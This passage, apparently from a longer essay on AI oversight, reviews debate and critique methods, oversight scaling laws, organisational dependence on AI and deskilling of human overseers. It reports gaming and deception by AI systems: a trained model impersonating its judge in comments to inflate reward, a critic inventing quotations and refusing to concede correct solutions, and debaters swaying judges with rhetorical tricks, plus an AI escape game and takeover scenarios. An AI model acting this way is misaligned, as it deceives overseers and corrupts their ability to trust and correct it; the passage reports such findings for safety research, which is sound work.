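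### Critics, debaters and provers

The simplest remedy is *critique*. One system produces an answer, the same system or another one lists the answer's flaws, and a person checks the list. This assumes that mistakes are easier to recognise than to find, which is often true. For example, someone who would never have noticed that a hospital left half its beds out of a count can confirm it with a phone call. The method also needs a critic that reports the serious flaws it finds and doesn't invent others.

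In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two equally capable systems argue for opposing answers. They take turns attacking each other's claims, and a judge picks the winner. Training rewards the winner, so each system has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

Chess shows why debate could help a weak judge. Suppose a system claims that White can force a win from some position, and there are far too many continuations for the judge to examine. If one debater plays White and the other Black, the judge sees a single game and only has to recognise checkmate. If both play perfectly, White wins exactly when the claim is true. Irving and his co-authors proved a general result of this kind. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises it as showing that debate with optimal play can answer questions in PSPACE when the judge works in polynomial time. PSPACE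 is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows moderately with the size of the problem, however long it takes. A polynomial-time judge can only do calculations whose length grows moderately with the size of the problem.

Real debaters don't argue perfectly, and most arguments don't end in a way that clearly shows who won. For debate to work in practice, it has to be harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie, and the judge has to notice when a refutation succeeds. The debaters must also really oppose each other, because two systems that cooperated could agree not to mention a flaw.

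*Prover–verifier training*, proposed in 2021 by Cem Anil and colleagues, is meant to make answers easier to check. A prover model writes solutions, and a smaller verifier model learns to tell correct ones from incorrect ones on problems with known answers. In one version, the prover is sometimes rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepts and sometimes for incorrect ones that fool it. The verifier then trains on the incorrect solutions that fooled it. After many rounds, the prover should have to explain its correct solutions clearly for the verifier to accept them. The method assumes that people can follow whatever a small model can follow, and that the verifier stays reliable on problems whose answers nobody knows.

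### Debate with people as judges

In the best-known early success, from Akbir Khan and colleagues in 2024, a judge had to answer a question about a text that only the debaters could read. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, both human and AI, answer more accurately, and making the debaters more persuasive helped further. Having an opposing debater mattered. Recchia and colleagues note that when a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, a stronger adviser made the judges less accurate.

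A hidden text is a convenient stand-in for superior knowledge, but the official could read all the hospital records and still not know what they imply. Later in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that when no text was hidden, debate did not consistently beat letting AI judges answer the question directly.

The newest experiments use people as judges and no longer involve a hidden text. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge pairs of statements about ten unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. About half started with a false belief about the general topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, each making three short contributions.

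Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy changed little, from 51.3% to 48.8%, when the judges could instead question a single adviser. Debate can therefore correct people who start out wrong, and it did so with a fairly recent model. But random guessing would have scored 50%, and an overseer who is wrong about four times in ten is not much protection. Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when the researchers combined several judges' verdicts and gave more weight to confident judges. Letting the judges discuss the case afterwards did not improve accuracy further.

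A protocol that helps one kind of judge may not help another. When weaker AI models acted as judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reported an earlier experiment on claims about COVID-19, in which AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% with debate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

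Debaters can also win over judges with rhetorical tricks. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had AI systems argue over who committed the crime in four detective stories. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or an early framing that it kept returning to, while the evidence in the story stayed the same. Across 369 human judges, these tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. Only 30% of the judges could say afterwards which side had used a trick.

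The real effect could be smaller, because Liu and colleagues kept only manipulations that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, which probably selected the more effective ones. It could also be larger, because they did not tailor the arguments to individual judges. They also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the truthful side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so some of that difference may be because two of the stories were harder.

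### Debate during training

Irving and his co-authors intended debate mainly as a training method, but until recently there was little evidence about how well it would work as one. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind team trained a model on mathematics problems using the verdicts of a weaker AI judge. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

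When the judge saw only the solution, the model learned to fool it by inserting comments that impersonated the judge, eventually in almost every answer. The judge's analyses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and accuracy fell even as the reward kept rising.

The team then trained the same model to also play a critic. The solver's reward was the fraction *r* of the judge's eight votes that favoured its solution, and the critic's reward was 1 − *r*. With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy did not collapse. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on correct answers. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because without known answers nobody can tell when accuracy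 has peaked and training should stop.

The critic was sometimes dishonest. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions but was rewarded for defeating them, and late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. In early experiments without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing at great length. With an even weaker judge, it often invented quotations from the solution, and the judge believed them. Letting the solver reply undid much of the damage.

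Kenton and colleagues used no human judges, and mathematics has definite answers that most policy questions lack. They also point to a condition that *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) identified: debate without further training helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A critic no better than the official at judging vaccine plans would give her more to read but little help.

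### How success falls as the gap widens

If overseers will always be weaker than the systems they judge, it matters how fast their success falls as the gap grows. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, borrowed the Elo ratings that chess players use. If an overseer has rating *O* in some contest and the system has rating *S*, the overseer's chance of winning is

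*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*S* − *O*)/400))

If the ratings are equal, the power of ten is 1 and the chance is 1/2. If the system is 400 points ahead, the chance is 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%.

The researchers also modelled how a player's rating in one contest depends on general ability. Below some level of general ability, a player can't do the task at all, and above some higher level, extra ability brings no advantage, as in noughts and crosses. Between these levels, the rating rises in a straight line, whose slope can differ between the overseer and the system. A gap of 400 points in general ability can therefore mean a large gap in one contest and hardly any in another.

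They fitted these lines to four contests between language models and estimated the overseer's success at a general gap of 400 points:

- 51.7% in debate
- 13.5% in Mafia, a party game in which players try to identify a secret killer
- 10.0% at finding hidden malicious code
- 9.4% in a simulated attempt by an AI to escape from a company

In a single contest, a 9.4% chance of success corresponds to a deficit of about 394 points. Debate looks by far the best largely because a judge who picks a side at random wins half the time. At this gap, the judge's skill adds almost nothing. More encouragingly, stronger debaters were no better at fooling the judge on the main set of questions, and stronger judges were better at finding the truth.

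Overseers might do better by working in stages, where people check a slightly stronger system, which then helps check a stronger one. All the stages have to succeed, so their probabilities multiply. For example, a system might be 400 points ahead of its overseer in general ability, with each point adding one point of skill at the oversight task. If an overseer of equal ability would have a 400-point advantage in that task, overseeing the system in one step succeeds half the time. Two stages of 200 points each succeed about 76% of the time, and both succeed about 58% of the time. But if an overseer of equal ability would have no advantage, one step succeeds 9% of the time and two stages together only about 6%. Working in stages therefore helps only when the task favours the overseer over a system of equal ability.

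These estimates are based on simple games and on models that behaved deceptively because researchers told them to, and they use public votes about chatbots to measure general ability. They also treat the stages as independent, although a flaw that one overseer misses might make the next overseer less reliable. I trust the direction of the results more than the percentages.

### Explanations and evidence

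Most AI products help users judge an answer by attaching an explanation to it. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 208 people with no fact-checking expertise. For each of eight claims, participants saw an AI system's verdict and how certain it was, as a percentage, and could open the two documents behind the verdict. One group read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of what made the system more or less certain, and a third got no real explanation. Participants then had to accept the verdict or say that the claim needed more research.

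Participants accepted 73.4% of correct verdicts and 35.7% of incorrect ones. Neither the presence nor the kind of explanation made a significant difference, although participants said they found explanations useful. The certainty score influenced them more: they accepted 62.6% of verdicts with high certainty and 46.5% of those with low certainty. The researchers had balanced the claims so that certainty was unrelated to correctness, which meant the score could not help participants identify correct verdicts.

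People said they used the evidence most. Nearly two-thirds opened both documents for every claim, perhaps because the documents were on the same page rather than behind a link. Those who had an explanation opened fewer documents. This could have been efficient, but it also means that people can rely on an explanation and skip the reading that would have exposed its mistakes.

The experiment can't show how much access to the evidence improved people's decisions, because every participant had it. The documents were also short, and the instructions described them as reasonably reliable. Some participants trusted passages more because they contained statistics. For the vaccine plan, the equivalent evidence would be the case reports and hospital records of forty districts, which the official can open but can't finish reading in time.

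### Who judges the critic?

All these methods face the same objection. If the official can't judge the system that wrote the plan, she may be no better at judging the system that criticises it. She could ask a third system whether the critic is right, but then she has to judge that one too. Recchia and colleagues call this a potential "dependency trap", because people most want AI's help where their own judgement is weak, but they need that judgement to know whether the help is any good.

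Some evidence supports this worry. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026), an expensive AI judge praised a bug in a program that dealt with time intervals. When the researchers asked it to write the program itself, it succeeded only once in three attempts and made variants of the same mistake. A cheaper model, which had not accepted the faulty program, succeeded all three times. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) similarly found that AI auditors looking for illegitimate shortcuts in solutions to science problems missed them when the problems were too hard for the auditors to solve. The auditors also applied different standards. Two flagged about 26% of the same 300 solutions, and a third flagged 46%.

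One reply is that a judge doesn't have to trust a critic who points to something she can check. The official can phone a hospital about its missing beds, or open the document to see whether a quotation was invented. In the detective debates, judges whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for other judges. That is only a correlation, and more careful judges may both have noticed the evidence and chosen better. But it fits the idea that critics are most useful when they direct attention to particular facts.

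An AI critic can help a person judge another system's plan when the dispute comes down to a fact she can look up in time, but not when the critic says the plan assumes the wrong rate of spread and the other system replies with six studies. The critic can also mislead her with true details by picking only those that support its case. And after she confirms one mistake, she still doesn't know how many others the critic missed.

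Another response is to use several independent critics, because even someone who can't judge any of them can see that they disagree. Disagreement is a good reason to delay signing or to call in a human expert. Agreement is less informative, because critics can share the same errors, as can human experts who learned from the same teacher. *SLMJury* (2026) tried every three-member jury from a pool of five AI judges. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best judge alone, because the top judges made most of the same mistakes.

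*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases in which one AI judge was confident but wrong according to the answer key. In 82 of them, the median verdict of three other AI judges had the same error. Some of these might be mistakes in the key, but where the key was right, counting the judges' votes would not have warned a user of the error.

Using different models seems to help. When Carro and colleagues let seven AI judges built on different models discuss a debate, the judges' accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%, while seven copies of one model got slightly worse. The ministry could test its own critics on plans with known faults to see whether they make different mistakes.

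The most ambitious reply is that people don't have to trust every system involved. Someone who uses a machine-checked proof needs to trust the statement and the checker but not the system that found the proof. Debate extends this idea to arguments. Neither debater has to be honest, as long as each has a reason to expose the other's false claims and the judge can settle the point that decides the dispute.

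AI can help people judge AI when a task divides into parts that someone can check separately, and when the links between them that must be taken on trust are few and simple. Otherwise, small doubts add up. If a conclusion depends on ten judgements and each has an independent 95% chance of being right, all ten will be right only about 60% of the time. A contractor that supplies both the AI planner and the AI critic also has an incentive not to sell a critic that exposes the planner's flaws.

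Even if the critic is right about the missing beds, the official learns only that she shouldn't sign this plan. She still doesn't know how much vaccine the district should get.

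## When reliance becomes dependence

If the official refuses to sign, somebody still has to distribute the vaccine, and the ministry no longer has the staff to plan that quickly by hand. Her right to refuse is therefore only as useful as the ministry's alternative to the system. Reliance means acting on a system's output without working out the answer independently. It becomes dependence when the person or organisation cannot stop within an acceptable time and without unacceptable harm or expense.

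Heavy use alone does not make someone dependent. A taxi driver who follows a navigation app on every trip relies on it, but if she knows the city, she could delete it and lose only a few minutes a day. Someone who has a chatbot write two-line emails out of habit could also stop and lose very little.

Emotional attachment is also different from dependence. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it introduced GPT-5, and some users grieved as if they had lost a friend. The company restored the older model for paying customers within days. Most of the grieving users could still have used GPT-5 to answer their questions, so losing a model they loved did little to stop them from getting things done. People can also depend on a system without being attached to it, as when a payroll office depends completely on software that all its staff hate.

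### Putting a number on it

Dependence can be expressed as a number between 0 and 1. The following measure is only an illustration, not an established standard. Let *N* be the output an organisation has to produce, and let *R*(*T*) be the part of it that the organisation could produce without the system after a time *T*, within an agreed budget. Then

*D*(*T*) = 1 − *R*(*T*)/*N*

Suppose an agency has to make 1,000 decisions a day. It once employed 20 people who each made 50. Now an AI system makes the decisions, and the five remaining staff could manage only 40 each because they are out of practice. If the system stopped tomorrow, they would make 200 decisions a day, so *D* = 1 − 200/1,000 = 0.8.

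If the five had kept their old speed, they would make 250 decisions and *D* would be 0.75, so nearly all of this agency's dependence comes from missing staff rather than lost skill. *D* also depends on the time allowed. If the agency could hire and train ten more people within three months, fifteen people would make 600 decisions a day and *D* would fall to 0.4, but without a hiring budget it would stay at 0.8.

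The measure treats all decisions as equally important, although the staff would presumably start with the urgent ones. It also depends on what quality of decision is considered acceptable. The vaccine official could divide the doses by population in an afternoon, so if any lawful plan will do, her ministry is hardly dependent. If the plan has to take account of hospital capacity and travel between districts, *D* is close to 1 for the first few months. Managers could therefore hide their dependence by lowering the standard.

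### How the option to stop disappears

Organisations usually automate tasks to save money, much of it on salaries. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) mentions that Snap cut its planned headcount as soon as AI was generating 65% of its code. It also cites a Stanford analysis in which employment among younger software developers had fallen 20% since late 2022. AI may not be the only cause, but a firm that trains fewer juniors now will have fewer experienced people to fall back on later. Anthropic's finance chief, however, said the company had hired many more people because AI made each of them more productive.

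Other work then comes to depend on the system's output. If decisions come to cost much less, the government may give the agency 4,000 a day instead of 1,000. Even if all 20 of the original staff were still there and worked at their original speed, they could make only a quarter of those decisions, so *D* would be 0.75. The agency can become dependent without dismissing anyone, by taking on work that people never did.

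Competition can force organisations to rely on AI more than they would choose to. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small steps, without any AI system seizing power. In its economic argument, AI systems eventually make better and faster decisions than managers about matters such as investment and supply chains. A firm that insists on close human oversight falls behind those that don't, and may go out of business. A company can also copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train, and the employer must pay payroll taxes and comply with labour law.

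Kulveit and colleagues add that expectations alone can create dependence, through what they call *anticipatory disinvestment*. If people think AI will soon do a task, firms stop training staff for it and students stop learning it. This makes the switch to AI more necessary when it comes, even if the forecast was premature.

Some companies already push their staff to use AI. Jacobs reports in *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* that Google considers AI use in some performance reviews. Meta wanted 65% of the engineers in some teams to write more than three-quarters of their code with AI in the first half of 2026. Such targets fit the competitive argument, but executives may also be following a fashion.

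Finally, the option to stop using the system lapses because nobody exercises it. Manuals go out of date and former staff retire. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on how much understanding human oversight requires, point out that these losses are hidden while the system works. On an ordinary day, an agency that could restore 20% of its output without the system looks the same as one that could restore 90%. They expect oversight to collapse abruptly once people's understanding falls below some threshold, but they support this with an argument, not measurements. The agency could measure how much it can still do by switching the system off for a day every few months and counting the decisions its staff make.

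### Would people let this happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the gradual scenarios for including only feedback that makes matters worse. He thinks it implausible that a society would slide towards catastrophe without noticing or resisting. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements and demand new policies, so a trend can stop or reverse. He cites the idea that a technology only creates an option, and that people decide whether to take it.

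This is a good objection to treating the outcome as inevitable. It is a weaker objection to the claim that reversing course gets harder with time, and Jedlička includes lock-in among the mechanisms that will shape the future. Before the purchase, a public campaign could stop the agency from buying the system. Once *D* is 0.8, the same campaign would have to persuade people to accept that four-fifths of the decisions will go unmade until the agency has rebuilt its staff.

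*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a post on the Alignment Forum, questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad. People are selfish and often incompetent, and an AI system that reliably pursued their interests might govern better and even increase their effective control. The post also asks why people couldn't deal with the problems as they emerge. By contrast, once the danger of an AI takeover or an AI-assisted coup is apparent, it may be too late to act.

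The first point is right about a system that pursues people's interests, but someone has to establish that it does and keep checking as the system changes. Dealing with problems as they emerge is sensible as long as people can see the problems and act on them without too much disruption. Problems are harder to see in an opaque system, and the disruption from acting on them grows as people come to depend on it.

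### Who reviews the code

Software is the best place to look for these mechanisms because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record nearly everything they do. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 25% in October 2024 and 50% in autumn 2025. Engineers still review the code. *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written by AI* (Thubron, May 2026) quotes Anthropic's finance chief, who put the company's share at "90%-plus".

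These companies sell AI, and some of their figures cover new code while others cover code that AI only helped with. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that nobody has measured AI's share of code across the whole industry. It cites a survey in which 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted an average of 42% of their code in 2025.

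A high share doesn't establish dependence, since the engineers might be able to write the same code themselves, only more slowly. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides more revealing evidence from a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that it would use AI to double its engineers' output within a year. The technology chief measured output in *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues can examine before the changes take effect.

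The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI. Total pull requests had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

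| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a human reviewer's written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Humans approved about half of all pull requests without comment, both before and after. The share of changes that developers had to undo did not rise, and He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. They warn that their measures would miss slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain. The company was also unusually keen on AI and did not limit spending, so other companies may see smaller effects.

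If the tools disappeared and developers returned to their old pace, their output would fall from 44.3 pull requests to 21.2, which makes *D* about 0.52. In their main estimate, the researchers attribute only a 1.46-fold increase to AI, which would make *D* about 0.32. Measured against the company's output in early 2025, *D* would be zero. So the company depends on the tools to the extent that it has promised its customers the larger output.

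This calculation assumes that developers could work as fast as before on code that AI wrote and fewer people read. Reviewers catch mistakes, and a second person also learns what the code does by reviewing it. When a human approves a change without reading it properly, or only a machine reviews it, there may be nobody at the company who understands the code.

Other studies find similar strain, but the evidence is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public projects for AI research. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those that did. Weighting the results by contributor eliminated the gap, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused it. Among "fleet operators", the most heavily automated group, the review rate fell below 30%, but it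 had already been only about 50% before AI agents were in use.

Handing code review to AI does not necessarily relieve reviewers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no survey evidence that AI review removes the difficulty of keeping up. Its interviews suggest that teams may adopt AI review because they are already overloaded.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

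*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), by Bun's creator Jarred Sumner, describes a striking example of one person directing more code than anyone could read. Bun is a program that runs software written in JavaScript, and it has more than 22 million downloads a month. It consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory largely by hand, and memory mistakes kept causing crashes. Sumner directed its conversion to Rust, a language that prevents many such mistakes automatically. He estimated that three engineers who knew the code would need about a year to convert it, and said the team would never have done so.

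Instead he used Claude, and the conversion took 11 days and about $165,000 of computing at list prices. Up to about 64 copies of the model worked at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, and at least two others looked for errors in it. Sumner watched the process, read samples and changed the instructions when he saw a recurring fault. He works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and had bought Bun in December 2025, so the account is not independent. But Willison (2026) checked his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found evidence that it was already running on the version of Bun that Claude wrote.

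Sumner could accept a million added lines because Bun had an unusually good set of tests. The tests, about 60,000 of them, contained more than a million checks and were written in TypeScript, so they worked equally well on the old and new versions. He merged the new code only after it passed every test on every platform, with none skipped or deleted. The conversion still introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed.

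One bug shows what the tests could miss. The old program added a file to a list inside an *assertion*, a line that checks whether something is true. Zig ran that line in every version of the program, but the Rust equivalent runs only in the version developers use for testing. In the version customers get, the file never reached the list. The two lines look almost identical, and to find the cause, somebody had to know what the line was for.

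Tests let people keep checking whether a program still does what it used to do, no matter who changes it or with what tools. They are less help when the program has to do something new, or when it fails in a way that nobody thought to test. In those cases, a programmer has to understand how the parts fit together. Lin and colleagues similarly say that people who oversee code don't need to remember the syntax, but do need to be able to reason about what must always hold, how the program could fail and why it is structured as it is.

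The Bun team kept much of this understanding because the new Rust code closely follows the old Zig code. Sumner says anyone who understood the Zig can understand the Rust. If Claude disappeared, the team could probably continue by hand, though more slowly. A company would be much worse off if AI had written a new program and its tests and nobody had read either. Its staff could still learn the code, but it would take time. At an assumed 500 lines an hour, one person would need nine months of full-time work just to read the roughly 780,000 lines of Bun's Rust version once.

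### When a service stops

Companies have lost access to AI services, but mostly for short periods or with a substitute at hand. When ChatGPT failed for many users around the world for much of 10 June 2025, they could wait, do the work themselves or open a rival product. The same month Windsurf, which makes AI programming software, said Anthropic had cut off most of its direct access to Claude models with less than five days' notice. Windsurf's customers could switch to other companies' models or connect their own Claude accounts.

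The company studied by He and colleagues stopped using Cursor, one of its two AI programming tools, in February 2026. Its output kept rising because most developers had already moved to Claude Code. An organisation can therefore be independent of any one supplier and still depend heavily on AI.

An earlier episode is closer to a test of what happens when people lose AI altogether. In the spring of 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after an order from the data-protection authority. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared Italian programmers with others in Europe. They found that the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. More Italians began using tools that get around such blocks, so some of the programmers may have recovered because they got ChatGPT back.

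These cases suggest that dependence on particular AI services was still fairly shallow. None of them involved the situation the argument is mainly about, in which an organisation loses all its AI systems after dismissing the staff who could do the work. ChatGPT was only four months old when Italy lost access to it, and hardly anyone had reorganised a workplace around it.

### The comparison with electricity

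People might reply that deep dependence is normal. A modern city without electricity loses its water pumps, lifts, traffic lights and payment systems, so its *D* is close to 1 for most of what it does. Hardly anyone thinks it should keep the means to manage without electricity. If people accept this dependence, depth alone can't be a reason to reject dependence on AI.

Blackouts are expensive and sometimes deadly, but people accept their dependence on electricity partly because the failures are obvious and engineers understand the grid well enough to restart it. When Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025, everyone noticed at once. Engineers restored nearly all of the supply by the next morning, and investigators later traced the collapse to excessive voltage.

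AI systems can fail in the same obvious way, and the comparison holds for those failures. Hospitals have generators and test them regularly. An agency could likewise keep a second AI supplier, or a system it runs on its own computers, and practise switching over. It might reasonably decide that this is enough, and that paying 15 extra people to stay in practice would waste money.

Dependence on AI differs from dependence on electricity when an AI system keeps running but produces bad decisions. A simple meter can show whether the voltage is right, and electricity from any power station does the same job. No such meter exists for a vaccine plan, and a backup AI system trained on similar data may make the same mistake. Electricity also leaves decisions to the people who use it, so a surgeon operating under electric light still judges where to cut.

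Regulation could make AI more like electricity in some respects. Governments can require suppliers to keep spare capacity and to give notice before they withdraw or change a service. These rules would not help the vaccine official with a plan whose errors are hard to notice. She would know within minutes if the system went down and could divide the doses by population instead, but she might have no reason to use that fallback if the system sent too little vaccine to the worst-hit district.

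## How overseers lose the ability to judge

The official will use her fallback only if she notices something wrong with the plan, and years of supervising the system may make her less likely to notice. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about industrial plants and aircraft, explains how this can happen. Engineers automate a process because a machine controls it better than a person does, then ask a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people are bad at watching something that rarely goes wrong, and taking over requires skills they no longer practise. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators so rarely have to step in.

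Writers on AI often use "deskilling" to cover several separate problems. An overseer may still have the skill but stop paying attention. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite available evidence against it, and *complacency* is the habit of checking too little because the system is usually right. A skill can also decay because the overseer no longer uses it. Newcomers may never acquire it, because a machine now does the work their predecessors learned on. Bainbridge foresaw this last problem, since the operators of her day had once run their plants by hand but the next generation would not have.

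The difference matters because the problems take different amounts of time to fix. If the official skims the twelfth plan because the first eleven were fine, a scare could make her read carefully again the next day. An analyst who last allocated vaccine five years ago would need practice, and a recruit who has never done it would need training from someone who still can.

### Inattention

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In an experiment that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005, volunteers searched for tools in cluttered images similar to airport X-rays. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

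Experts who see wrong advice from a machine often follow it. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The researchers had chosen these ratings themselves, and 12 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment didn't measure how well the radiologists would have done alone. The radiologists also knew that no patient's treatment depended on their answers.

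Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a similar trial with a language model and 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult the model's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored about 73%, compared with 85% for the others. The course evidently did not fully protect them from the errors, though there was no untrained group to show how much it helped.

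These experiments lasted hours at most, whereas overseers may watch a system for years. An opinion piece in Social Europe describes what that might look like in a newsroom. In September 2023 the Norwegian newspaper VG published an AI-written summary falsely saying that someone had shot the footballer Erling Haaland, who had only posed as a Viking for a photographer. At some Norwegian papers an editor now reads every summary before publication. The writer expects that an editor who finds no mistakes for a month will keep reading but take less in. This is only a prediction, though it is plausible and fits Wolfe's results.

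Careless approval could also make the system worse, because developers often train agents on signals such as whether users approved an action. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which tired overseers approve whatever sounds fluent, training then favours confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, and the next overseer becomes even less likely to look closely. This could happen without anyone intending it, as in the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

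### Decay of a skill once held

The best-known evidence that AI erodes professional skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Some of these growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, so hospitals track each doctor's *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) examines four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021 to mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. After its introduction, the date of an examination determined whether the system was on. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found adenomas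 in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Fortune (2025) reports that Romańczyk was surprised by the result and suspected that overreliance on AI was part of the reason.

Some of the drop may have causes other than AI. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the patients in the two periods differed and that the researchers could not fully adjust for this. The researchers also had no data on how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which can strongly affect how much they find. Budzyń and colleagues add that Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres had room for more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382.

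In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, below the 28.4% they had achieved without it in the first. The later patients may simply have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues suggest another explanation, that using AI on some days may make doctors worse on the others. If so, trials that compare examinations with and without AI will exaggerate its benefit. Their data can't show which explanation is right. The number of advanced adenomas per examination, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

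Even if AI caused the whole drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They had an average of 28 years' experience and probably would not forget what an adenoma looks like within three months. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when it is off, in which case the most famous study of deskilling measured inattention instead. They cite one experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less while using such a system, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support.

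A Norwegian trial supports this reading. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 doctors who performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found a growth at least 5 millimetres across.

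| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.

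The Norwegian result does not rule out a decline in skill. The experienced doctors found no more with AI than without it, so perhaps they never relied on it. Their results are compatible with odds of finding a growth from 24% lower to 12% higher after the AI was gone. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The whole group was also still gaining experience, which could have hidden a decline.

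The same difficulty affects *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, in which Taishi Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one centre for three years. The *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports results for 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving, and the others showed no significant change. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in the Polish study. The evidence that AI erodes doctors' skills is therefore still weak.

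Pilots have long worked with automation. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues published a test of 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying skills were a little rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising failed instruments. These are closer to the skills an overseer needs. But the researchers had no earlier measurements of the same pilots, so some pilots may never have been good at these tasks.

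### Skills that never form

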